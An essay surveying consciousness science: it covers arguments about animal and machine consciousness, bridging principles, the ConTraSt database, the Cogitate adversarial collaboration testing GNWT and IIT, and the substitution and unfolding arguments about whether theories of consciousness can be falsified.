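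The power grid is a good example of a case too unlike the ones that gave us reason to trust the measure. But Love's argument seems too strong when applied to patients. People couldn't check high temperatures by touch either, and they trusted their instruments because several kinds agreed and a well-tested theory explained why. A patient's brain also resembles the brains in the benchmark far more than a power grid does. The less a case resembles those who can report, the more the result depends on assuming that the link between the measure and experience still holds.

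### Three ways of reasoning about animals

Researchers studying animals have nothing like the benchmark of 150 people. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, points out that theories of consciousness have concentrated on adult humans, and especially on vision. Researchers therefore must decide what to measure while still refining their concept of consciousness, which makes it hard to separate the features any conscious creature must have from those humans happen to have. Choosing a theory doesn't always help either. As McKilliam notes, information travels widely through a snail's nervous system, but it is unclear whether this counts as a global workspace.

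The traditional way to justify belief in other minds is by analogy. In humans, certain behaviour and brain activity accompany experience, so if a fish shows similar behaviour or brain activity, it probably has experiences too. Another way is inference to the best explanation, in which we conclude that the fish is conscious because nothing else explains its behaviour as well. Negro and Mudrik (2025), in *Extrapolating other consciousnesses*, argue that neither is good enough alone.

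Arguing by analogy from people to fish is risky because fish also differ from people in many ways, and any of the differences might matter. Medical researchers have the same problem when a cancer treatment works in mice and fails in humans. Defenders of the analogy reply that one good example can be enough if it belongs to a natural kind. If you drop a hen's egg and it breaks, you don't need to drop a seagull's egg to know what will happen. But this reply works only if behaviour is linked to experience as dependably as shells are to fragility, and showing that requires a further argument.

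Inference to the best explanation has the opposite problem. Suppose a fish learns quickly that a pattern has changed. We need a theory of what experience explains before we can say that it explains this learning better than an unconscious process. We developed that theory by studying humans, so using it here assumes that it holds for fish, which is what we wanted to find out.

Negro and Mudrik propose combining the two in what they call analogical abduction, abduction being another name for inference to the best explanation. It goes roughly as follows:

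1. The fish is similar to humans in relevant ways that anyone can observe.
2. We have a good model of how those features are connected with experience in humans.
3. If the fish had experiences, a similar connection would account for its features.
4. No other hypothesis is better.
5. So the fish probably has experiences.

The similarity gives us a reason to consider the hypothesis without first assuming that a human theory applies to fish. We use the model to judge which similarities matter. If recurrent processing theory were right, for example, we should look for signals looping back to earlier visual areas, and we could ignore traits such as scales.

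| Argument | What has to be true | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | The link between the observed features and experience holds beyond humans | The differences may matter |
| Best explanation | Experience explains the features better than any unconscious process | It assumes that a human theory applies to the animal |
| Analogical abduction | The similarities are the relevant ones, and we have a good model of the human case | Researchers have not agreed on such a model |

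Researchers can badly misjudge animals if they are wrong about which similarities matter. According to Mikhalevich, researchers long believed that birds' brains were too small, and built too differently from mammals' brains, for sophisticated thinking. Then crows and parrots turned out to be very good at solving problems, and researchers recognised that one region of the bird brain works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex. They should have been looking for the same function, not the same structure. But this example concerns intelligence, which people can test by setting a crow a problem, and there is no equally direct test of whether the crow experiences anything.

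Shared ancestry can strengthen the case that some animals are conscious. Suppose that apes and humans inherited a behaviour from a common ancestor, and that it goes with experience in humans. If the behaviour is unconscious in apes, evolution must have produced two versions of it, one with experience and one without. It is simpler to suppose that evolution produced only one. This reasoning is much weaker for octopuses, because our last common ancestor with them was probably a very simple creature and their complicated behaviour almost certainly evolved separately from ours.

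Negro and Mudrik accept that their form of argument is weak for now. It can justify taking seriously the hypothesis that a fish is conscious, but not accepting it, because researchers don't agree about the human case or about how much similarity is enough. They think weak arguments can still guide policy, since waiting for certainty could mean allowing a great deal of suffering. That seems right as long as people remember that a decision to protect an animal doesn't show that the animal has experiences.

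### Machines

Negro and Mudrik give three reasons why the argument is harder to apply to machines. Machines share no evolutionary history with us, and people disagree about whether anything made of silicon could be conscious. Engineers may also have built a machine to display the features that go with consciousness in humans, so finding those features would be weaker evidence than finding them in a fish. Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi went further in *Nature* in 2026, judging that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be or become conscious, however intelligent it is. *Unconscious by default?* (Fleming, 2026) describes their three main arguments: that intelligence and consciousness are different, that running the right computation may not be enough for consciousness, and that on some theories consciousness depends on what a system is made of. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological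 naturalism*, Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

Fleming replies only to the first argument. Seth, Block and Tononi count anything a system does as intelligence, so for them no ability found in a machine can be evidence of consciousness. Yet researchers have learned about human consciousness largely by studying what people can do, such as monitor their own thinking. Fleming thinks experiments should decide whether such abilities require a living body, and adds that engineers might one day reproduce any biological feature that proved necessary. This is a fair objection to a definition that settles the matter in advance. But an experiment could show only whether a machine has the abilities, and someone who thinks experience depends on being alive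 could accept the result without changing their mind.

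## How theory shapes the reading of neural data

People with different views of what consciousness requires can disagree about recordings of human brains as well as about machines. Chalmers (1998), in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, traced the difficulty to the lack of a "consciousness meter", an instrument that would detect experience directly. With such a meter, researchers could record a person's brain and note which activity came and went with experience. Chalmers thinks such a meter is impossible to build in principle.

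### Bridging principles

Researchers rely on what Chalmers calls bridging principles, which are assumptions, made before the experiment, that link something observable to experience. The most common one is that if people say they see red, they are having an experience of red. A slightly wider one is that people are conscious of whatever they could report, since nobody thinks we are conscious only of what we mention.

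Monkeys can't say what they see, so researchers who study them need a wider principle still. They count a monkey as conscious of something if it can use the information directly in many different ways. If a monkey could press a bar when a red light came on, but could do nothing else in response to the light, we might suspect an unconscious connection between the two. Chalmers calls this wide usefulness global availability, and sets out the search for a neural correlate roughly as follows:

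1. People are conscious of something exactly when it is globally available.
2. Something is globally available exactly when a certain brain process occurs.
3. So people are conscious of something exactly when that brain process occurs.

The experiment supports only the link between availability and the brain process. Researchers seldom write down the bridging principle, which links availability to experience.

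If researchers reason this way, any correlate they find will be a mechanism that makes information available, because they were looking for one. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), consciousness is something very like this. Finding such a mechanism is therefore poor evidence for GNWT over rival theories in which experience doesn't require availability. The finding also can't explain why availability comes with experience, since the researchers assumed that it does.

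Chalmers listed 20 suggestions for the neural correlate of consciousness, from oscillations in the cortex to quantum effects inside cells, and compared them to the many particles in physics. But some of the suggestions may be compatible. One process might make sights available and another might make sounds available, or two researchers might be describing the same process at different levels of detail.

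According to Chalmers, experiments can't test the bridging principles, except perhaps when people experiment on their own experience. That may be a little too strong. If two principles nearly always agree and one gives strange answers in a few cases, researchers have some reason to revise that one, much as they used thermometers to correct judgments of temperature made by touch. But they still have to decide which answers are strange, and people with different theories will decide differently.

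### One recording and three readings

A hypothetical experiment shows how much the interpretation of neural data can depend on theory. Researchers show a volunteer a faint photograph of a face 100 times while recording from the front and back of her brain. She says she saw the face on 50 trials. On those 50 trials and no others, a burst of frontal activity occurs about 400 milliseconds after the photograph appears.

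She also has to say each time whether the face was a man's or a woman's, and she gets this right on 35 of the 50 trials when she says she saw nothing. Signals loop back from later visual areas to earlier ones on 80 of the 100 trials, including all those on which she says she saw the face.

If we assume that she experiences the face exactly when she says so, the burst matches her experience perfectly. But suppose we assume instead that she can do better than guessing only when she experiences the face. Let n be the number of trials on which she denied seeing the face but experienced it. If she was always right on those trials and guessed on the others, then:

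n + (50 − n) / 2 = 35

That makes n 20, so she experienced the face 70 times, 20 of them without a burst. Someone who thinks looping signals are enough for experience will say she experienced it 80 times.

| What we assume goes with experience | Trials with experience | Trials with both experience and the burst |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that she saw the face | 50 | 50 |
| Doing better than guessing | 70 | 50 |
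| Looping signals in the visual areas | 80 | 50 |

If we assume her reports are right, the burst is a candidate for the neural correlate of consciousness. Under either of the other assumptions, the burst accompanies reporting the face, or being ready to report it, but she can experience the face without it. More accurate equipment wouldn't help, because all three readings are consistent with the same measurements. Removing the report wouldn't be enough either, since researchers would still need a principle for telling when she was experiencing the face.

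### What the ConTraSt database found

Researchers' choices about which recordings to make and how to interpret them tend to go with particular theories. In *Theory as adversarial collaboration*, Cleeremans discusses a 2022 study in which Yaron and others examined 365 papers published between 2001 and 2019. The papers reported 412 experiments, and each interpreted its findings in light of at least one of the four leading theories. Yaron and others put the experiments into a public database called ConTraSt.

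Most of the papers mentioned only one theory. Only 35 per cent of the experiments set out to test a theory's predictions, and 7 per cent tested the predictions of more than one. In another 41 per cent, the researchers used a theory to interpret the results afterwards. Just 15 per cent of the experiments challenged any theory, although those that set out to test one did so more often than the rest.

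Yaron and others then had a computer program predict which theories each experiment would support, using only its methods. The program, a random forest, builds many decision trees, each of which sorts experiments by a series of questions, and combines their votes. The information it used included:

- whether the researchers compared overall states, such as waking and deep sleep, or compared the experience of some particular thing with its absence;
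- whether people had to report what they experienced;
- whether the researchers measured awareness by asking people to describe their experience;
- whether they measured connections between brain areas.

For each experiment, the program learned from the other 411 and then predicted whether the experiment supported GNWT, integrated information theory (IIT) or recurrent processing theory. Only 12 experiments concerned higher-order theories, too few to include. The program's predictions were right 80 per cent of the time.

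Much of that 80 per cent accuracy is possible without knowing the methods. If 30 experiments in 100 support a theory, anyone can be right 70 per cent of the time by always guessing that an experiment does not support it. In the database, a program that knew only how often each theory received support would have been right 68 per cent of the time. Knowing the methods therefore removed about two fifths of the errors, which is a real improvement but less dramatic than 80 per cent sounds.

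The program's most useful clue was whether an experiment compared states or contents. Of the experiments that supported IIT, 79 per cent compared states, while 73 per cent of those supporting GNWT and 97 per cent of those supporting recurrent processing theory compared contents. When Yaron and others looked only at experiments on states, the program did no better than chance. For experiments on contents, adding the recording technique raised its accuracy from 57 to 63 per cent. Much of the program's original success therefore seems to come from this one large difference between the experiments, though the smaller groups may have had too little data to reveal others.

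Cleeremans points out that the result doesn't necessarily mean that researchers are biased, because the theories don't always target the same aspect of consciousness. Similarly, a doctor's equipment often indicates whether the diagnosis will concern the heart or the skin, and the diagnosis may still be right. But proponents of all four theories make claims about both states and contents, so they can't attribute every difference to studying different things.

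Other patterns in the database are harder to explain innocently. Together, the findings implicate almost the entire brain, but when they are sorted by the theory they support, they form four different maps, each largely matching that theory's predictions. The reported timing of consciousness also differs. Among experiments designed to test a theory, the first sign of consciousness came at 340 milliseconds on average in those that supported GNWT, which predicts a late sign, and at 228 milliseconds in those that supported recurrent processing theory.

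Researchers also have a good deal of freedom in identifying these signs. Different experiments placed the P3, the family of brain waves that includes the P3b, anywhere from 130 to 908 milliseconds after the stimulus. Yaron and others accepted each paper's interpretation without checking whether its findings were reliable, so the database shows how researchers have supported their theories but not which theories are false.

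It does give a reason to discount much of that support. A result favours a theory only to the extent that it would have been less likely if the theory were false. Suppose a certain experimental design would support a theory 85 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false. Someone who began undecided should become only 51.5 per cent confident after one supportive result, and about 65 per cent confident after ten independent ones. If the theory would pass a stricter test 85 per cent of the time if true but only 20 per cent of the time if false, a single pass should raise that person's confidence to 81 per cent, which is more than ten supportive results from the weaker design would justify.

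### The Cogitate experiment

In 2018 a group met at the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, to plan tests of this stricter kind. The result was Cogitate, an adversarial collaboration, in which rivals design an experiment together and put their predictions on record before seeing the data. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan. Its co-authors included Dehaene for GNWT and Tononi and Koch for IIT.

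Six laboratories with no commitment to either theory collected the data, two for each of three methods. Functional MRI tracks blood flow and is good at showing where activity occurs, while magnetoencephalography (MEG) picks up the brain's magnetic fields and is better at showing when. The third method used electrodes inside the brains of people with severe epilepsy. The researchers planned to develop the analyses on half of the data and then repeat them on the other half.

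Participants in the first experiment saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each for half a second, one second or a second and a half. In some blocks they looked for a particular face and a particular object, so other faces and objects were relevant to the task but letters and shapes were not. In other blocks they looked for a particular letter and a particular shape, so faces and objects were irrelevant. Participants could plainly see every picture, so activity that occurred only when a picture was relevant could not be necessary for seeing it.

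The researchers used decoding to find out which brain areas carried information about the pictures. They trained a program to distinguish faces from objects using brain activity recorded when the pictures were relevant to the task, then tested it on activity recorded when they were irrelevant. According to GNWT, the program should still succeed with activity from the prefrontal cortex, since a conscious picture is broadcast from there whatever the task, while according to IIT it should do best with activity from areas towards the back of the brain.

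The theories also differ about what should happen in the brain while a picture stays on the screen. GNWT predicts a burst of frontal activity, called ignition, when the picture appears and another when it disappears, with little in between, because the workspace needs updating only when something changes. In IIT, the experience is identical to a cause-effect structure, so the brain activity underlying that structure should last as long as the experience.

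The consortium published its results in *Nature* in 2025, with data from 256 people. The table lists the main results as reported in *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026).

| Theory | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GNWT | Prefrontal activity carries the content of experience, whatever the task | It carried the category of the picture, but not which individual face or object it was, and carried its orientation only in MEG |
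| GNWT | Ignition occurs when the picture appears and again when it disappears | There was a strong response at the start but no ignition at the end |
| IIT | Activity at the back of the brain lasts as long as the picture | It did, in the occipital and lateral temporal cortex |
| IIT | That activity carries the content throughout | All three methods could detect the orientation, but the activity did not represent it throughout |
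| IIT | Visual areas at the back of the brain stay synchronised with one another | There was no sustained synchronisation |

GNWT's most serious failure was that researchers did not find the ignition it predicted at the moment pictures disappeared, and IIT's was that they did not find the synchronisation it predicted. Insensitive equipment is unlikely to explain the missing ignition, because the same frontal sites responded strongly when pictures appeared and other areas responded when they disappeared. The decoding results also raise the possibility that the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only an abstract part of an experience, such as the presence of a face.

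GNWT's proponents have published their own interpretation of the data. The protocol also allowed defenders of either theory to explain a failed prediction. It predicted ignition when a picture disappeared only "if this offset is consciously detected", so someone could suggest that people paid no attention to the disappearance of a picture that didn't matter to them. That explanation would need separate evidence about what people noticed.

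IIT's defenders could respond to unfavourable results in a different way. Nobody can calculate phi for a whole human brain, so the researchers measured synchronisation as a sign of the cause-effect structure that the theory is about. Defenders could reject that measure and keep the theory. They could also give up the claim that consciousness depends mainly on the back of the brain, which the protocol describes as an auxiliary prediction, without giving up IIT's central idea.

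Cogitate also relied on a bridging principle. Melloni and colleagues assumed that people experience a clearly visible picture for as long as it is on the screen and they are looking at it. The assumption is natural, and the researchers tracked people's eyes and planned a separate check on how visible the pictures shown for longer were. But Fallon and Pitts, who co-authored the protocol, have since questioned in The Transmitter whether waking experience is a continuous stream. If the experience of an unchanging face comes and goes, the lasting activity at the back of the brain may follow the picture on the screen rather than the experience. IIT's success in predicting that activity would then be weaker evidence for the theory.

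The first experiment also couldn't separate activity that goes with seeing a face from activity that a face would cause even if nobody saw it, because people saw every picture. The protocol includes a second experiment to separate the two, in which a demanding task makes people miss some of the pictures.

### How much depended on agreeing beforehand

Without any agreement, researchers could have reported the same measurements as support for either theory. One team could have reported that activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture, as IIT predicts. Another could have reported that frontal activity carried the category of the picture even when the category was irrelevant, as GNWT predicts. Both reports would have been accurate, and in ConTraSt they would have counted as two more supportive experiments. The missing ignition and synchronisation counted as failures because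 the two sides had said in advance that they expected them.

The New York Times (2025) reported that champions of both theories had endorsed the experiment. Their endorsement matters because a critic can easily derive a prediction that the theory's supporters would disown. Getting it took some work because both theories are very abstract. Monash Lens' *How does consciousness work?* points out that getting rivals to agree on anything testable was an achievement in itself.

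Agreeing on which results would count as failures doesn't settle how much those failures should count against a theory. The protocol had already classed some possible negative results as less conclusive because they might come from limits of the methods. The consortium declined to give a verdict on either theory. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who devised adversarial collaborations, had advised the team not to expect even decisive results to change anyone's mind. According to Monash Lens, such stubbornness can be useful because nobody knows which approach is right and the field benefits if people pursue several. That defence works only if other people, who are less attached to the outcome, are willing to give up on a theory that keeps failing.

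In 1998, Koch bet Chalmers that researchers would find the neural signature of consciousness within 25 years. He conceded in 2023, and Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* reports that Cogitate's results supported the concession.

The experiment also tested predictions that aren't unique to GNWT or IIT. Some higher-order theories share GNWT's prediction that the prefrontal cortex carries the content of experience, and recurrent processing theory shares IIT's prediction about the back of the brain. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige conclude that such a test counts against a class of prediction rather than a particular theory. By the same reasoning, a successful prediction can't favour one theory over another that also makes it.

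To see how common this is, they examined 12 accounts of consciousness. Ten concern what happens when a person becomes conscious of something, and by their reading, nine of those ten predict some signature in the cortex. Of the 45 experiments that tested theories, 32 used emotionally neutral pictures and none used emotional material. Under a looser rule for including experiments, six of 57 used emotional material. They chose the accounts and studies by judgement, and some of the neglected measures they list come from a theory of their own, so the figures don't describe the whole field. Still, researchers who keep measuring where and when the cortex responds to neutral pictures will learn little about theories that differ mainly over something else.

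### Later collaborations

The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funded Cogitate, set up five such collaborations. One of them, INTREPID, compares IIT with active inference and neurorepresentationalism. Both of these accounts are based on predictive processing, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects the predictions that fail. Active inference adds that the brain acts on the world to make its predictions come true. Neurorepresentationalism holds that conscious experience is a rich representation of the body and its surroundings, drawn from several senses at once. The University of Amsterdam names Tononi as the lead for IIT, Karl Friston for active inference, and Cyriel Pennartz for neurorepresentationalism.

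Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025) describes a project that uses behavioural tests, electrical recording, brain imaging and optogenetics, which switches neurons on or off with light. One of its questions is whether inactive neurons can contribute to experience. According to integrated information theory (IIT), they can, because the theory concerns what a system would do in every possible state. In IIT, a silent neuron is part of the cause-effect structure as long as it could fire.

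IIT implies that disabling a group of silent neurons would change experience even if nothing else in the brain changed. This prediction is unusually distinctive, but it will be difficult to test. The person or animal should behave exactly as before, so someone who relies on behaviour will say that the experience hasn't changed. Researchers would have to find a case in which disabling the neurons had some effect that both sides accepted as a sign of experience.

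*Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (2025) compares the three theories. Corcoran, Haun and colleagues, including Tononi, Friston and Pennartz, wrote it, and they call it an adversarial review. The university and the foundation describe INTREPID's experiments but report no results from them.

Another plan, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2026), extends the contest between GNWT and IIT to monkeys and mice. Researchers can record from and interfere with specific groups of neurons far more freely in animals than in people, but they must rely on a less secure bridging principle because animals can't say what they saw.

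### Whether the grand theories have earned their place

Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen think researchers have given grand theories of consciousness too much attention. In October 2026 they published *Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?* in *Neuron*. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that their answer is no. Goodale is a former president of the field's main scientific association, and Owen is its president-elect.

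They argue that the theories' central claims are often too vague and flexible to be proved wrong. Supporters can blame a negative finding on how the test was carried out, or treat a contradictory one as a limit on where the theory applies. The trouble is partly that people use the word "consciousness" for being awake, being aware of the surroundings and having a sense of self. Cogitate fits the complaint fairly well, since Goodale and Owen note that both theories survived largely intact although the data challenged predictions from each.

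Their example of a better approach is Owen's 2006 scan of the unresponsive woman who imagined playing tennis. The scan addressed a practical question, whether imaging could reveal awareness that doctors missed at the bedside, and nobody had predicted the result from a grand theory. They add that physics also began with careful observation, of falling bodies and the movements of planets. They accept that consciousness science needs theories but want new ones that follow from solid data.

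Others think the tests of grand theories have been worthwhile. Anil Seth, whose view Highfield also reports, argued that Cogitate was valuable because it made the theories clearer. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) similarly concluded that the contest had no winner but could still count as progress. This defence is modest because a theory can become clearer without becoming more likely to be true, though a clearer theory is easier to reject in later tests.

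A more basic reply is that data mean little without a theory to interpret them. When governments were planning to spend heavily on mapping the activity of every neuron, Block argued in *Consciousness, Big Science and Conceptual Clarity* that even very detailed maps would be far from enough to explain how the mind works. Highfield once argued, with two colleagues, that big data in biology needs big theory, yet he sides with Goodale and Owen about consciousness.

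The two sides may partly be talking about different things. Owen's experiment required a bridging principle, that anyone who deliberately follows such an instruction is conscious, and Chalmers is right that every such experiment needs one. But supporters of GNWT, IIT and higher-order theories could all accept this principle, and so could someone with no theory of consciousness. Goodale and Owen can therefore admit that researchers always bring assumptions to their data and still deny that researchers need a grand theory.

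The perturbational complexity index came from an idea close to integrated information theory (IIT). Without that idea, its inventors might never have thought of compressing the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. But doctors trust the index mainly because it gave the right answers for people who could report their experience, and they could go on using it if IIT turned out to be false. The theory was a useful source of ideas, even if it has little support as an account of what consciousness is.

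Researchers need a theory more when they study animals, because they have to decide which similarities to humans matter, and they can't decide that by careful observation alone.

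## Whether a theory of consciousness can be proved wrong by experiment

Goodale and Owen complained that grand theories are too vague to refute and that supporters can always explain away a bad result. Other critics think the problem is how researchers test theories of consciousness, and that it would affect even a precise theory with open-minded supporters.

According to Kleiner and Hoel's *Falsification and consciousness* (2020), testing a theory of consciousness requires a prediction and an inference about what a system experienced. Researchers derive the prediction from the theory and from data about the inside of the system, such as a brain scan. They usually draw the inference from a report. Suppose a theory implies, given a woman's brain scan, that she is seeing a cat. The scan can't show that the theory is wrong, so researchers also need her report. If she says she sees a dog, the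 theory could be wrong or her report could be mistaken, so the mismatch counts against the theory only if we have more reason to trust the report.

Kleiner and Hoel argue that this arrangement creates a dilemma. If internal workings and reports can vary independently, nearly every theory of consciousness is already false. If the reports determine the predictions, no experiment could show that a theory is false.

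### The substitution argument

The first half of the dilemma goes roughly as follows:

1. A theory predicts what a system experiences from its internal workings, and for any set of workings there is another for which it predicts something incompatible.
2. Researchers infer what the system experiences from its report.
3. The workings can change while the report stays the same.
4. So for any report, there could be two systems that both make it, but for which the theory predicts incompatible experiences.
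5. Researchers draw the same inference about both systems, so it conflicts with the theory's prediction for at least one of them.
6. This holds for every report, so either every inference from a report is wrong or the theory is false.

It is enough that the second system could exist and that testing it would have refuted the theory, even if nobody builds it.

A very simple machine can illustrate this. It watches for three seconds, during which there is at most one flash of light per second, and then turns on a lamp if the number of flashes was odd. Suppose we accept the lamp as a report of what the machine saw. An engineer could build the machine in two ways:

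- The loop has a single switch whose setting feeds back into itself. Each second, the switch flips if there is a flash and otherwise stays as it was.
- The chain has three switches and uses each of them once. Switch A turns on if there is a flash in the first second. Switch B turns on if either A is on or there is a flash in the second second, but not both. Switch C does the same with B and the third second.

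If flashes occur in the first and third seconds, the loop's switch turns on, stays on and then turns off. In the chain, A and B turn on but C doesn't. The lamp stays dark in both designs, and it also responds the same way in both to each of the other seven possible patterns of flashes.

| Theory | Loop | Chain | Could a report count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system is conscious if and only if it contains feedback | Conscious | Not conscious | Yes, if we trust the chain's report |
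| A system is conscious of whatever it reports | Conscious | Conscious | No |

If we infer from the lamp that the loop experienced the flashes, we have to infer the same about the chain, and the feedback theory is wrong about the chain. The other theory passes every test, but only because the prediction and the inference both come from the lamp, so we could have known it would pass before switching on the machine.

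Kleiner and Hoel call this second situation strict dependence. It affects behaviourism, the view that being conscious is just behaving in certain ways, and arguably any version of global workspace theory that equates being conscious of something with having it available for report. A theory that also specifies which brain events make information available can fail a test, as global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT) did when the Cogitate researchers found no ignition at the moment a picture disappeared. But the substitution argument applies to such a theory, because some other system might make the same reports without ignition.

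Physicists seem to avoid the dilemma. To test a theory of how temperature depends on the motion of molecules, they can measure the motion in one way and the temperature in another, with a thermometer. Kleiner and Hoel say consciousness is different because researchers assume that a person's physical state determines both the brain scan and the report, so neither gives independent access to the experience. But the motion of molecules also determines what a thermometer reads, so the contrast is less clear than they suggest. If experience is physical in the way that temperature is, a report might depend on experience much as the reading depends on temperature. Consciousness researchers still lack a well-tested theory for judging when a report is unreliable, which physicists have for thermometers.

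### The unfolding argument

The substitution argument generalises one that Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) made in *The Unfolding Argument* against integrated information theory (IIT) and recurrent processing theory. They call these causal structure theories because both identify consciousness with how a system's parts affect one another.

The loop is a tiny recurrent network, in which signals feed back, and the chain is a feedforward network, in which signals travel only one way. Engineers unfold the loop into the chain by replacing one switch used three times with three switches used once each. Mathematicians have proved that a feedforward network with enough units can match any input-output behaviour as closely as one likes. There could therefore be a feedforward network that gives all the same answers as a person in an experiment on binocular rivalry. According to IIT, that network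 would experience nothing, because phi is zero in any feedforward network.

The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists study consciousness using physical measurements that are based on subjective reports.
2. For any recurrent network, there are feedforward networks with the same inputs and outputs.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such networks without looking inside them.
4. Researchers can't use internal activity as a sign of consciousness from the outset, because they are trying to find out which activity goes with consciousness.

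Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT is false if feedforward networks can be conscious. If IIT's supporters insist that these networks can't be conscious, the theory is outside science, because no evidence could support or refute that claim.

Unfolding also works in reverse. An engineer can raise a system's phi as high as they like by adding a component with a high phi and another that cancels its effect on the output. By choosing the right component, the engineer could in principle build a system that reports seeing a cat when, according to IIT, it is smelling ham.

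He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, describe two networks with exactly the same behaviour. One is a recurrent network of four noisy units with a phi of 0.28 bits, and the other is a feedforward chain with a phi of zero. For any input, both give each possible output with the same probability after the same delay, so no number of such trials can help researchers tell which network they are testing. If they can also record one unit inside the network, they typically need only about 17 trials to identify it with odds of 20 to 1. But even after learning how the network was built, they would need IIT or another theory that treats feedback as essential to conclude that only the recurrent one was conscious.

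The fourth premise is reasonable at the start of an investigation but less reasonable later. A brain measure can become a sign of consciousness once researchers have calibrated it on people who can report, as they did with the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Such calibration doesn't help much with an unfolded network, which is very unlike the people used for it.

### Whether the argument assumes functionalism

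Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) describes an early reply from defenders of integrated information theory (IIT), who said that the unfolding argument presupposes functionalism. They think it is fair to use what we know about a person's internal workings when comparing the person with a black box that gives the same answers.

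*When philosophical nuance matters* traces the argument to a behaviourist methodology and objects that the same reasoning would make functionalist theories unscientific too. Doerig and colleagues had denied this, saying that the argument does not apply to functionalist theories because unfolding a network need not destroy the function that matters. For example, they designed a feedforward network that still broadcasts information, as global workspace theory requires, by copying it from layer to layer, where other parts can read it.

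*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2025) argues that functionalist theories face the same problem, because one can substitute programs as well as networks. For example, two programs can sort the same list by different steps. Anything a computer can calculate has a shortest program that calculates it, even if nobody can find that program. If the theory's prediction changes when we swap in the shortest program, we get a mismatch. If the prediction stays the same, it depends only on the inputs and outputs, and the theory is trivial. The network that Doerig and colleagues designed broadcasts information, but a huge table listing the answer to every input would give the same answers without broadcasting anything.

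Others have tried to protect functionalism. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, offers a proof that substitutions don't exist for a broad class of functionalist theories. Hoel replies to this kind of criticism that a theory is unfalsifiable if its predictions always change along with the reports. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues instead that unfolding preserves only what happens at a system's boundary. If a theory also requires a certain internal organisation, the unfolded system doesn't meet its conditions for consciousness. That does follow from such a theory, but we would still need evidence that internal organisation makes a difference to experience.

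The unfolding argument assumes that reports are our basic evidence about experience. Someone can accept this without accepting functionalism, the view that experience is a function. But to conclude from that assumption that IIT is false, we also have to trust the reports of the unfolded network.

Hoel argues that present large language models aren't conscious, since a table of answers could in principle replace one, and no testable and informative theory could count the table as conscious. The argument assumes that a true theory of consciousness would be testable and informative. If no experiment could test the true theory, the argument would show only that scientists couldn't find out whether the models were conscious. Hoel thinks theories based on continual learning avoid the dilemma in humans, and cites a recent proof that a fixed feedforward network can't replace every recurrent network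 that keeps changing as it learns.

### Reports from unfamiliar systems

Hardly anyone would take the lamp as evidence that three switches had seen a flash. If the lamp conflicted with the feedback theory, most people would doubt the lamp as evidence before they doubted the theory. The same is true of an unfolded network's answers. Its engineer designed it to give the same answers as the original, so it would give them whether or not it experienced anything.

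One could therefore count only human reports when testing theories. Kleiner and Hoel reject this because it implies that the behaviour of other animals carries no information about consciousness. If an animal acted as though it were in pain and a theory implied that it felt nothing, the animal's behaviour could not count against the theory. But we can trust some reports more than others without ignoring all non-human ones. An octopus pulling away from something harmful is some evidence of pain, partly because nobody built the octopus to imitate us.

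Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, argue that defenders of IIT face a harder problem, because accepting the theory would undermine the reasons for accepting it. If a system's reports could be the same whatever it experienced, they say, we can't trust our own reports either. But IIT's founders derived the theory from what they took to be obvious features of their own experience, such as its unity.

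This seems to go too far. Someone could build a fake thermometer that always reads 20 degrees, but that doesn't make ordinary thermometers unreliable. In human brains, the causal structure that IIT identifies with experience might also normally produce reports of experience, even if an engineer could separate the two in a machine. IIT's defenders still have to show that it does, and the agreement between people's reports and the theory's axioms isn't enough to show this.

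### Tests on human brains

The substitution argument is weaker when researchers compare the same kind of brain in different conditions, as they do in practice. Kleiner and Hoel's main proof assumes that any internal data could go with any report. That isn't true of people, since nobody answers questions while their cortex is silent, but people's reports don't strictly determine their brain activity either. Kleiner and Hoel accept that a relationship between full independence and strict dependence, which they call lenient dependency, would avoid both halves of the dilemma, though they know of no current theory or method that achieves it.

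Another version of the proof requires only the smallest internal change that would alter the theory's prediction. Such changes may be possible in a human brain, perhaps using magnetic stimulation, but researchers would have to find them, because mathematical proofs about networks don't establish that they exist.

Tests on people can also produce clear evidence against a theory. If a volunteer had chatted with the researchers while scoring only 0.2 on the PCI, that would have counted heavily against the idea that conscious brain activity is both integrated and differentiated. It would have done so even if an engineer could one day build a feedforward machine that chats just as well.

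Doerig and colleagues accept that causal structure may be a good marker of consciousness in humans. A feedforward network usually needs many more units than a recurrent one to do the same task. To count flashes for an hour, the feedforward chain would need 3,600 switches and the recurrent loop would need one. Doerig and colleagues suggest that brains are recurrent because a brain has to fit inside a skull, and that high phi happens to go with being awake because integrating information is useful. This could explain why measures inspired by IIT work in hospitals even if consciousness isn't integrated information.

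But part of the problem remains inside the skull. Doerig and colleagues imagine surgeons replacing the parts of a patient's brain that process sound with a feedforward implant. The implant sends the rest of the brain exactly the signals it would have received before, so the patient still says they enjoy the sound of rain. A supporter of IIT may have to say that the patient's experience of sound has changed or gone, though the patient sincerely denies it. This is the reverse of Cohen and Dennett's perfect experiment, in which the patient might experience red but denies it.

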